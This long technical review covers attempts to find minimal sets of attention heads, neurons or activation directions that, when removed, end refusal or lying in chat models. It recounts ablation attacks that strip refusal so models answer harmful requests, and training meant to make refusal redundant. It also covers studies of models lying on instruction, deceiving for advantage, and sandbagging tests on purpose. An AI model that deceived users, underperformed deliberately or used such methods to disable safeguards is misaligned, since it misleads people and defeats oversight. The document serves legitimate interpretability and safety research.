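If refusal depended only on the three heads, an OR gate would predict no change until the third head was removed, an AND gate would predict a complete loss after the first, and a sum would predict some loss with each removal. The results look most like a sum. On AdvBench, for example, the three successive losses are 4.8, 6.3 and 6.9 points.

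Averages can't show whether the heads' contributions add together, though. Perhaps 5% of the requests depend entirely on the first head, another 6% on the second and another 7% on the third. Each head would then be a single point of failure for its own requests, and the average would rise just as smoothly. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could remove each head alone and list which requests the model then answers. If the contributions add together, removing all three heads should also make the model answer requests that it still refuses when only one is removed.

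The first step is also partly a result of how the heads were selected, because Deng and colleagues labelled a head as a safety head if removing it increased harmful answers. The comparison with random heads shows that the effect isn't general damage, but it doesn't correct for this selection.

At a threshold of one half, the three heads are not a cut set on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The test doesn't apply to MaliciousInstruct because, with these prompts, the intact model already answers more than half of the requests.

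Removing three heads of another kind, "continuation heads", made the model safer. It answered 11.2% of the AdvBench requests instead of 16.0%. Removing heads can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, as *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* had already found for reasoning models.

Safety heads also seem to do different jobs in different models. When asked directly whether requests were harmful, Llama-2 recognised 89.0% of the harmful ones, but only 51.5% without its safety heads. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 97.1% with or without them, so its safety heads probably control the refusal that follows recognition. If refusing requires both steps, they form an AND gate, and adding backups for one step does not protect the other.

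### When important heads can be spared

*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) reports that in three other chat models, zeroing up to 20 highly ranked heads left refusal largely intact.

A head can matter to refusal without belonging to any small cut set. Other heads may compensate when it is removed, or it may be one of many small contributors whose total stays above the threshold without it. Heads that are active during refusal but not needed for it may also rank too high. Ablation tests only the effect of removing a component. A component that sends a wrong signal can do more harm than a missing one, as the neurons behind true-or-false verdicts showed.

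A failed exhaustive search is more informative than a failed ranking, which provides little evidence about cut sets it didn't propose. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports such a search in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, where no single head or layer was necessary for refusal. Because the search tried all 336 heads, the smallest cut set of heads has at least two members for those prompts and that kind of ablation.

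### Training refusal to use more heads

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) aimed to make refusal depend on more heads. They worked with four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 harmful requests, they ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the "refusal direction", a pattern in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then removed up to 200 of the top-ranked heads and used a safety classifier to judge the answers.

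Removing a moderate number of heads made all four models much more likely to give harmful answers. In the published examples, removing 20 to 50 heads, about 2% to 5% of a model's total, turned a refusal into a harmful answer. That is a small share, but many more than the single head in Llama-2. When more than 100 heads were removed, one model, Qwen, increasingly replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant, and with 200 removed it did so 46% of the time. Huang and colleagues rightly treat this as confusion, not as a return of refusal.

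They then fine-tuned each model on 256 harmful instructions while switching off a random half of its heads at every step. To preserve other abilities, they mixed in ordinary instructions with all heads working. After this training they computed a new refusal direction, ranked the heads again and repeated the ablations. Harmful answers now increased much more slowly as heads were removed. The models also resisted four jailbreak methods far better:

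| Model | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38–100% | 0–0.7% |
| Llama-3 | 74–100% | 0–1.3% |
| Qwen | 81–100% | 0–2% |
| Qwen-2 | 75–100% | 0.7–21% |

The side effects were small. Of 28 scores on general benchmarks, 26 changed by less than two points, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before.

### Larger cut sets, or a weaker search?

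These results could mean that the training enlarged the minimal cut sets or that it made the ranking worse at finding them.

The tests before and after training provide different kinds of evidence. If removing the top 50 heads ends refusal, a cut set of at most 50 heads exists. If refusal continues, the test rules out only that group and, for a monotone behaviour, the smaller groups inside it. A model with 1,024 heads has about 3 × 10⁸⁵ groups of 50, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that testing every combination is infeasible.

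Recomputing the ranking was sensible because the old one might have been out of date. But the new ranking is still based on a single direction. If the training taught a model to refuse through several directions, heads that contribute to the others would rank low, even though a small cut set could include them.

The training method gives some reason to think that the smallest cut sets grew. With half the heads switched off at random, every head in a cut set of one is off in half of the training steps, and every head in a cut set of three is off in one step out of eight. The model can learn to refuse in those steps only by using other heads, so the training works directly against very small cut sets. But a cut set of ten heads is entirely off in only about one step out of a thousand, and a set of 50 practically never. This training should therefore remove single points of failure, but it puts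 little direct pressure on cut sets of several dozen heads.

Resistance to jailbreaks is useful separate evidence, because those attacks don't rely on the ranking. But they change the prompt and leave every head in place, so they don't test what happens when heads are removed. The comparison was also with the original models, not with models that had the same extra training without heads being randomly switched off, so some of the improvement may come from the additional training to refuse.

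### Searching again after each removal

In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a tougher test, using a search that adapts as it removes neurons. They trained models to refuse with the 8,000 neurons most important to refusal switched off, along with a random 15% of the rest. They then removed neurons from the original and trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, updating which remaining ones were most important as they went, until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the trained one.

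Both numbers come from a greedy search, so smaller sets might have the same effect. The threshold also seems mild. In a separate test, the trained model answered only 39 of 313 harmful requests after 10,191 neurons were removed over three rounds. So the 8,004 neurons probably don't form a cut set in the sense of ending refusal.

Xie and colleagues included the comparison that the study of heads lacked. After a standard attack that removed about 3,700 neurons, the original model answered 279 of the 313 requests and the fully trained one answered 9. Versions that had ordinary refusal training, or only one of the two kinds of switching-off, answered between 21 and 38. Most of the gain therefore came from more refusal training, and the deliberate redundancy added less.

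Another version, trained with only 1,000 important neurons switched off, answered none of the harmful requests under the same attack, but it also answered only 32.5% of harmless ones. A model that refuses nearly everything can appear to have no small cut sets, so a test of a safeguard needs to include harmless requests too.

*NeuronGuard* (2026) runs the repeated search during training. As new neurons take over refusal, the method identifies them and switches them off, which pushes the model to involve still more neurons.

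### The same safeguard, measured in directions

A safeguard that takes thousands of neurons to disable may still depend on a single direction. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing one direction from a chat model's activations suppresses refusal, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. The smallest cut set therefore has one member when measured in directions.

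Xie and colleagues also tested their trained models against this kind of removal. The table shows how many of the 313 harmful requests the models answered.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, trained | Llama-3.2-3B, original | Llama-3.2-3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| About 3,700 neurons removed | 279 | 9 | 176 | 7 |
| One direction removed | 299 | 289 | 133 | 17 |

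Training helped Llama resist both attacks. It helped Qwen enormously against the removal of neurons but hardly at all against the removal of a direction, probably because Qwen's replacement neurons write to the same direction as the old ones. Removing that direction would then block the effect of both sets of neurons, just as losing a shared power supply would stop both of the reactor's pumps.

A direction is less localized than a head. Many heads and neurons can contribute to it, and removing it deletes part of each one's output. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) looked for heads that feed a direction shared by refusals based on safety and refusals based on a lack of knowledge. The highest-scoring heads were in late layers in Llama and Qwen models but spread across many layers in Gemma. Ablating the top five heads reduced activity along the direction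 more than ablating random heads did, but this doesn't show that ablating those five is enough to end refusal. A model can therefore have a cut set of one direction while its smallest cut set of heads is much larger or still unknown.

### Several directions can still be fragile

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and every direction in a cone controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Typical pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Ablation showed that several components of refusal remained, so a direction that controls one kind of refusal may not be a cut set for another.

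If removing any one of several directions ends refusal, each is a single point of failure, not a backup for the others. Directions can also overlap, so removing one may remove part of another. The number of independent dimensions removed is therefore a better measure of a cut's size than the number of directions.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested this point in four chat models. Removing one direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%, so any other directions didn't work as backups. Six kinds of jailbreak prompt also weakened activity along this direction, by up to 83%, which shows that a single point of failure can matter even when attackers can't access a model's internals.

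Coalson and Hong call such models "fail-open" because they answer harmful requests after a partial failure. Engineers call a system "fail-closed" if it defaults to the safe state when it breaks, as the lock in Utrecht stays shut without electricity. Coalson and Hong use "fail-closed" for something closer to redundancy. In each of ten training rounds, they identify a direction that refusal depends on, then train the model to refuse without that direction or any found earlier.

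In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions afterwards raised harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. In a variant that removed only the newest direction in each round, harmful answers climbed steadily to 97% as the ten directions were removed, so those ten were a cut set.

The 1% is less impressive than it looks, because the model was trained to refuse with exactly those ten directions removed. A better test is to search for new directions, which Coalson and Hong did with two methods, removing one direction at a time. In the trained Llama-3, the rate of harmful answers was 0% with one method and 17% with the other, compared with more than 90% for both before training. In the other three models, neither method produced a rate above 1.5%. At a threshold of one half, no single direction that they found is a cut set after training, but these tests don't show whether two new directions together would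 be.

Explicit redundancy may not be needed for this. Averaged over the four models and both methods, the rate of harmful answers was 2.5% after Coalson and Hong's training and 5.5% after an older form of training that uses adversarially altered inputs. However, after the older training, Llama-3 answered only 18% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, compared with 92% after Coalson and Hong's.

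### Newer models

Refusals may be concentrated in one direction partly because so many of them begin the same way. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that refusal was less concentrated in models trained on refusals with more varied openings, and that removing a single direction weakened it less. If this finding is confirmed, developers could gain some redundancy with little effort by varying the wording of the refusals in their training data.

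*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found that recent open models such as Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3.1 are not uniformly more resistant to losing refusal than their predecessors. The methods for spreading refusal are still experimental, and their inventors applied them to finished models with at most 14 billion parameters.

### Cut-set size as a measure of robustness

The size of the smallest cut set would be a natural rating for a safeguard, but no study has measured it exactly for refusal in a chat model. A successful attack gives an upper limit on that size, and an exhaustive search that finds no cut set gives a lower limit. A developer could report both, along with the unit, the kind of ablation and the threshold. The gap between the two limits would show how much of the claimed robustness depends on attackers searching no better than the developer did.

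Establishing a lower limit takes a lot of computation. Zhou and colleagues estimated that testing heads by generating full answers would take about 850 hours on one A100 processor for a model the size of Llama-2-7b. If that covers each of the 1,024 heads once, testing all 523,776 pairs this way would take around 50 years. A developer could spread the work over many processors, or first screen the pairs with a faster test, such as whether the model starts its answer with a refusal. But if the screen wrongly classed even one pair as harmless, the lower limit would be invalid.

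Even the exact size of a minimal cut set wouldn't show how well refusal holds up against every kind of attack. After Coalson and Hong's training, Llama-3 withstood the removal of most directions, but it still gave harmful answers to more than 80% of requests when the attacker could write the first few words of its reply.

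## Instructed lying in Llama models: a cut set found by greedy search

Although a small cut set for refusal is a weakness, one for lying would help a developer switch that behaviour off. Two studies have found groups of attention heads in Llama chat models that are close to being such a set, at least for lies that the prompt asks for.

### Forty-six heads in LLaMA-2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) instructed LLaMA-2-70b-chat either to be honest or to lie, and asked it whether simple statements were true. They used only statements that a smaller Llama model classified correctly with more than 85% confidence, so wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance. With the best prompts, the model got over 95% right when told to be honest and under 5% when told to lie. Guessing would give about 50%, so a model scoring under 5% must have worked out the right answer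 and then reversed it.

They then ran the model on each statement under both instructions and copied attention heads' outputs from the honest run into the lying run. Copying all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find a smaller set, they left out one head at a time and kept the 46 whose omission lowered accuracy on a sample of 50 statements. Copying only those 46 gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific statements, compared with 64% for all 320.

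The behaviour is therefore not monotone. If lying counts as ended once the model gets three quarters of the statements right, the 46 heads are a cut set, but the 320 heads that include them are not. Campbell and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads inhibit lying, so overwriting them makes lying more likely.

Copying activations from the honest run removes a head's contribution, but may also bring in the right answer to that particular statement. Setting the heads to zero would be a stricter test.

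### What counts as a lie

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) used zero ablation on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 attention heads. In a typical prompt, the model is told to answer in one word, then told "Tell a lie or deceive the user", and then asked for the capital of Australia.

They wanted to separate lying from hallucination, in which a model gives a false answer without being told to. If P(truth) is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, then

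- P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth) when the prompt just asks the question, and
- P(lying) = 1 − P(truth) when the prompt also tells the model to lie.

P(lying) includes honest mistakes, so it measures lying only where the model knows the answer. The search therefore used questions on which P(hallucination) was below 0.1 and P(lying) was above 0.9. If an ablation brings P(lying) down to P(hallucination), the instruction to lie no longer makes the model less accurate.

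One strength of this behaviour test is that it counts nonsense as a lie, so an ablation can't pass by breaking the model. The study of single refusal heads in Llama-2, by contrast, counted nonsense as harmless.

### From layers to heads

Chat models process a few formatting tokens between the user's question and their own reply. Huan and colleagues examined the model's computation at these tokens using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which word that layer favours. At the question mark, late layers favoured the correct answer, "Canberra". At the formatting tokens, they favoured wrong cities such as Sydney, and the final answer was "Melbourne". Candidate answers also appear at these tokens when the model answers truthfully, so their presence alone isn't a sign of lying.

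To find out which parts mattered, they disabled components, mostly in windows of five layers, and averaged the results over 200 prompts. A second language model scored how good a lie each answer was.

- Zeroing MLP blocks at the formatting tokens reduced lying when the blocks were in layers 1 to 15.
- Stopping those tokens from attending to the subject of the question ("Australia") had the largest effect around layer 10.
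- Stopping them from attending to words such as "lie" had the largest effect around layers 11 and 12.
- Zeroing the attention output at the last token before the reply had the largest effect around layer 13.

These results suggest a chain in which the formatting tokens collect the subject and the instruction, and the last token reads the result. If every link is necessary, the chain is an AND gate and can be cut anywhere. But a lower score doesn't always mean that the model told the truth, because gibberish and unconvincing lies also lowered it. For the MLP blocks, Huan and colleagues confirmed that the model went back to telling the truth. The same ablations had little effect on truthful answers, apart from a drop at layer 2 that they attribute to a scoring error.

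Zeroing single heads in layers 13 and 15 showed that only a few had a large effect on lying, while the rest had almost none. Huan and colleagues then ran a greedy search over the whole model. At each step, they tried zeroing each remaining head and chose the one that reduced lying most, leaving it zeroed for later steps. With 12 heads zeroed, lying fell to the level of hallucination.

Those 12 heads are a cut set for instructed lying on these questions, with zero as the replacement value and the hallucination rate as the threshold. The paper doesn't say whether the same questions were used to choose the heads and to measure the result. If they were, the set might work less well on new questions.

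Only one example supports the claim that the result transfers to longer answers, and it used 20 heads instead of 12. Asked for a made-up answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a line cook from New Orleans. With the 20 heads zeroed, it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also had a few heads that mattered much more than the rest, but Huan and colleagues report no greedy search on that model.

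### Is 12 the smallest number?

The search tested 1,024 heads in the first round, 1,023 in the second and so on for 12 rounds, for a total of 12,222 groups. Testing every possible set of 12 would be infeasible. The table compares how long several searches would take, assuming that each group is tested on 50 questions and the model answers 100 questions per second.

| Search | Groups to test | Time |
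|---|---|---|
| Restore each of the 12 heads in turn | 12 | 6 seconds |
| Every smaller subset of the 12 | 4,094 | 34 minutes |
| Greedy search for 12 heads | 12,222 | 1.7 hours |
| All pairs of heads | 523,776 | 3 days |
| All groups of three | 178,433,024 | 2.8 years |
| All groups of 12 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

The greedy search found a cut set of 12 heads, so the smallest cut set has at most 12. It has at least two, because the first round tested every head alone and none was enough.

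The smallest cut set could have as few as two heads, because greedy search can miss heads that have no effect when zeroed alone. Suppose lying needs at least one of two interchangeable heads, A and B, and its strength also depends on 12 other heads that contribute a twelfth each. Zeroing A or B alone changes nothing, but zeroing both ends the lying. Greedy search never picks either, because zeroing one of the other 12 always visibly reduces the lying, so it returns those 12 heads when A and B would have been enough.

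In that example, the 12 heads do form a minimal cut set, because restoring any one of them brings back some lying. But greedy search doesn't guarantee even a minimal cut set. Suppose there are six questions. Zeroing head X makes the model honest on questions 1, 2, 4 and 5, zeroing Y does so on 1, 2 and 3, and zeroing Z does so on 4, 5 and 6. Greedy search starts with X, because it fixes the most questions, and then needs Y for question 3 and Z for question 6. X is then unnecessary, because Y and Z together cover all six questions.

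If lying is monotone, 12 tests are enough to check whether the set is minimal, because it is minimal if restoring each head on its own brings lying back. The search already did the test for the twelfth head when it found that the first 11 weren't enough to stop the lying.

If lying is not monotone, a smaller group might succeed even though every group of 11 fails. The researcher then has to test all 4,094 subsets other than the full set and the empty one. The results from LLaMA-2 suggest that testing them all is safer, and it would take only a third as many tests as the original search.

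Huan and colleagues report neither check. They also don't report looking for other cut sets, for example by repeating the search without the 12 heads already found. One set is enough for a developer who only wants to stop the lying. But if a second search found another dozen heads that worked equally well, calling the first dozen the location of lying would be misleading.

The pair search would be the most informative next step. It would take three days of computing and either find a cut set of two heads or raise the lower bound to three. Refusal takes much more computing to test, because judging it usually requires generating whole answers, while testing a one-word lie takes a single run of the model.

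In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) already compared pairs from a short list of learned features, which are patterns computed by a simpler stand-in for each MLP block. They told Qwen3-4B to keep a word secret and then asked for it. Of the ten features that appeared most often, two seemed central, one for secrets and one for obscuring information. Turning both down made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept it secret, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs of the other eight.

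Ten features form 45 pairs, though, so this leaves out the 16 that combine one of the two central features with one of the other eight. One central feature might be enough in one of those pairs. "Turning down" also meant subtracting five times a feature's activation, which leaves it at −4 times its normal value instead of zero. Turning all ten features up should have made the model more secretive, but it led the model to reveal the word in half of the cases where it had previously kept it secret. Some of the effect may therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from removing secrecy.

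### What else the heads do

A cut set for lying is useful only if the model can still do its other work. Metabolic engineers build this requirement into the definition of the sets they look for. Huan and colleagues measured side effects for a different intervention, shifting the model's activations along a direction associated with honesty. At full strength, this raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model was told to lie, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.3% to 59.7%. They report no such test for the model without its 12 heads.

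Evidence from other tasks suggests it's worth checking whether a circuit is specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions. They then removed each circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks. Removing a task-specific circuit should hurt its own task more than removing another task's circuit does.

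For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, it was 29.4 and 26.8 points. However, the neurons varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Those shared by at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. A cut set of neurons might therefore do less collateral damage but work on fewer prompts.

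These results don't directly apply to the 12 lying heads. Many of the circuits were mostly MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six circuits were MLP blocks. The lying heads are all attention heads, and the search chose them because removing them made the model answer correctly, so they can't be essential for recalling the facts in question, though they could be essential for something else.

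Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, measured one side effect in a related case, sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Their prompt gave the models an incentive to answer MMLU questions wrongly. The team grouped attention heads whose activations varied together, then zeroed the heads that lost the most connections to their group during sandbagging. They did this in four models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, using four ways of forming the groups.

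In all 16 combinations, zeroing the cut set restored more accuracy than zeroing the same number of random heads did on average. It also restored more than zeroing random heads from the same layers or random heads with similar numbers of connections. When the models were told to answer honestly, the ablation lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points. That is a small drop, but the test used only multiple-choice questions, so removing a head needed for writing stories or following other instructions might not affect the score.

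### Lying, or following an instruction?

The 12 heads might not be specific to lying. A model told to lie has to detect the instruction, recall the correct answer and give a different one, and it needs similar steps to write fiction or suggest wrong options for a quiz. Removing heads that carry the instruction would stop the lie without affecting anything that makes a model deceptive. In the Bezos example, nobody is deceived because the person who receives the false answer asked for it.

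The three differently worded instructions in the table all made the model answer most statements wrongly. Campbell and colleagues copied the same 46 heads for each one.

| Manner requested in the prompt | Correct before copying (scientific facts) | Correct after copying (scientific facts) | Correct after copying (range over six topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "inaccurate" | 2.5% | 44.0% | 30–53% |
| "lying" | 2.5% | 88.1% | 50–88% |
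| "deceptive" | 8.2% | 88.7% | 54–98% |

Copying the heads worked much less well for "inaccurate" than for the other two prompts, so the heads may have more to do with lying as such than with any instruction to give wrong answers. But Campbell and colleagues selected the heads with a prompt that called the model "lying, and deceitful", so the difference may only reflect how closely each new prompt resembles that one. The result also depended on how the reply began. When it began differently, accuracy on the scientific facts after copying rose to 73.6% for "inaccurate".

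A cleaner comparison would use an instruction to swap "True" and "False" without mentioning lying. Campbell and colleagues included such a prompt, but the model mostly gave correct answers instead of swapping them, so it can't settle the question.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, studied the same Llama model as Huan and colleagues. In each layer, they computed the direction that separates true statements from false ones. When the model is told to lie, this direction starts out parallel to the one in honest runs, begins to turn at around layer 9, and ends up pointing nearly the opposite way. It turns in a similar way when the model is told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and a left–right direction does the same when the model describes a scene from another person's point of view. The true–false direction doesn't turn clearly when the model hallucinates.

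A few heads in the middle layers seem to be involved. Copying their average activations from lying runs into honest runs shifted both the answers and the direction, while doing the same with random heads had almost no effect. Yang and colleagues ran this experiment only for lying, so we don't know whether the same heads reverse left and right. If they do, removing them would also harm the model's useful ability to take another point of view.

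A direct test would be to zero Huan and colleagues' 12 heads and give the model other tasks that require more than a plain answer, such as fiction, role-play or taking another person's perspective. If it failed at every one, the heads would be a cut set for something much broader than lying.

### Deception that nobody asked for

Developers worry more about models that deceive without instructions. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine recent models under conditions that might encourage deception, including incentives and pressure. In tasks that used software tools, it found that every condition increased deception in every model and that incentives had the largest effect in eight of the nine. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for deception on harmless questions that gave the model no hidden goal. Both studies measured behaviour and didn't try to locate it inside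 the models.

Even a prompt that doesn't tell the model to lie may supply the goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, compares this to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive listeners without having devised the strategy. He argues that a false statement is evidence of a deceptive mechanism only if the model favours it because misleading someone brings an advantage. One check is to remove the advantage and see whether the model still prefers the falsehood. The same check could show whether a cut set is specific to strategic deception. If it is, removing the cut set should end the falsehoods that bring an advantage but leave the model able to say false things on request.

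*The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to identifying a cut set for uninstructed deception. The study placed four reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, in five situations where deception gives them an advantage: a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze, giving financial advice, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. The prompts never asked for deception. Because the researchers knew the hidden cards or the car's defects, they could label most deception mechanically.

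To find where a model commits to deception, they cut off its reasoning after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations, and measured the share that ended in deception. They counted a sentence as a point of commitment if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points. Between 16% and 58% of the deceptive examples had one, depending on the model.

Merrill and Srivastava then looked for attention heads that support the committing sentence. They replaced heads' activations with those from an honest continuation of the same reasoning, and selected the smallest group of top-ranked heads whose replacement at least halved the sentence's average probability per token in the bluffing game.

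| Model | Heads replaced | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 | 0.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 | 4.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 | 3.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 | 8.3% |

The next table shows how far the committing sentence's probability per token fell on new examples, as a range over the four models.

| Heads replaced | Bluffing game | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 45.5–75.4% | 30.7–77.3% |
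| Random heads | mostly under 15% | mostly under 15% |

Heads chosen in a card game therefore also matter when a model sells cars or gives financial advice. This is better evidence of transfer than the single example for instructed lying. But the test concerns only one particular sentence, so we don't know whether the groups are cut sets for deception. Halving the average probability per token makes a particular 14-token sentence about 16,000 times less likely, but the model could still deceive using different words.

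The effect on actual behaviour was much smaller. When Merrill and Srivastava steered the selected heads of R1-Distill Qwen-7B in an honest direction for the first 50 tokens after the cut-off point, the share of continuations that ended in deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They consider this drop a lower bound on what steering could achieve, because the model could return to deception once the steering ended. Under a threshold of one half, the deception still counts as present.

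The maze labels also don't distinguish a dishonest guide from an incompetent one, because any move off the shortest route counts as deceptive.

The eight heads in R1-Distill Llama-8B would be a good place to look for a connection between the two kinds of lying. That model and the one Huan and colleagues studied both derive from Llama-3.1-8B, so their 1,024 heads correspond one to one. A researcher could compare the eight heads with the 12, then zero each group in both models. If removing the 12 also reduced deception in the card game, instructed lying would be a useful stand-in for strategic lying. If it didn't, a developer who had disabled instructed lying would still need a separate cut set for strategic lying.
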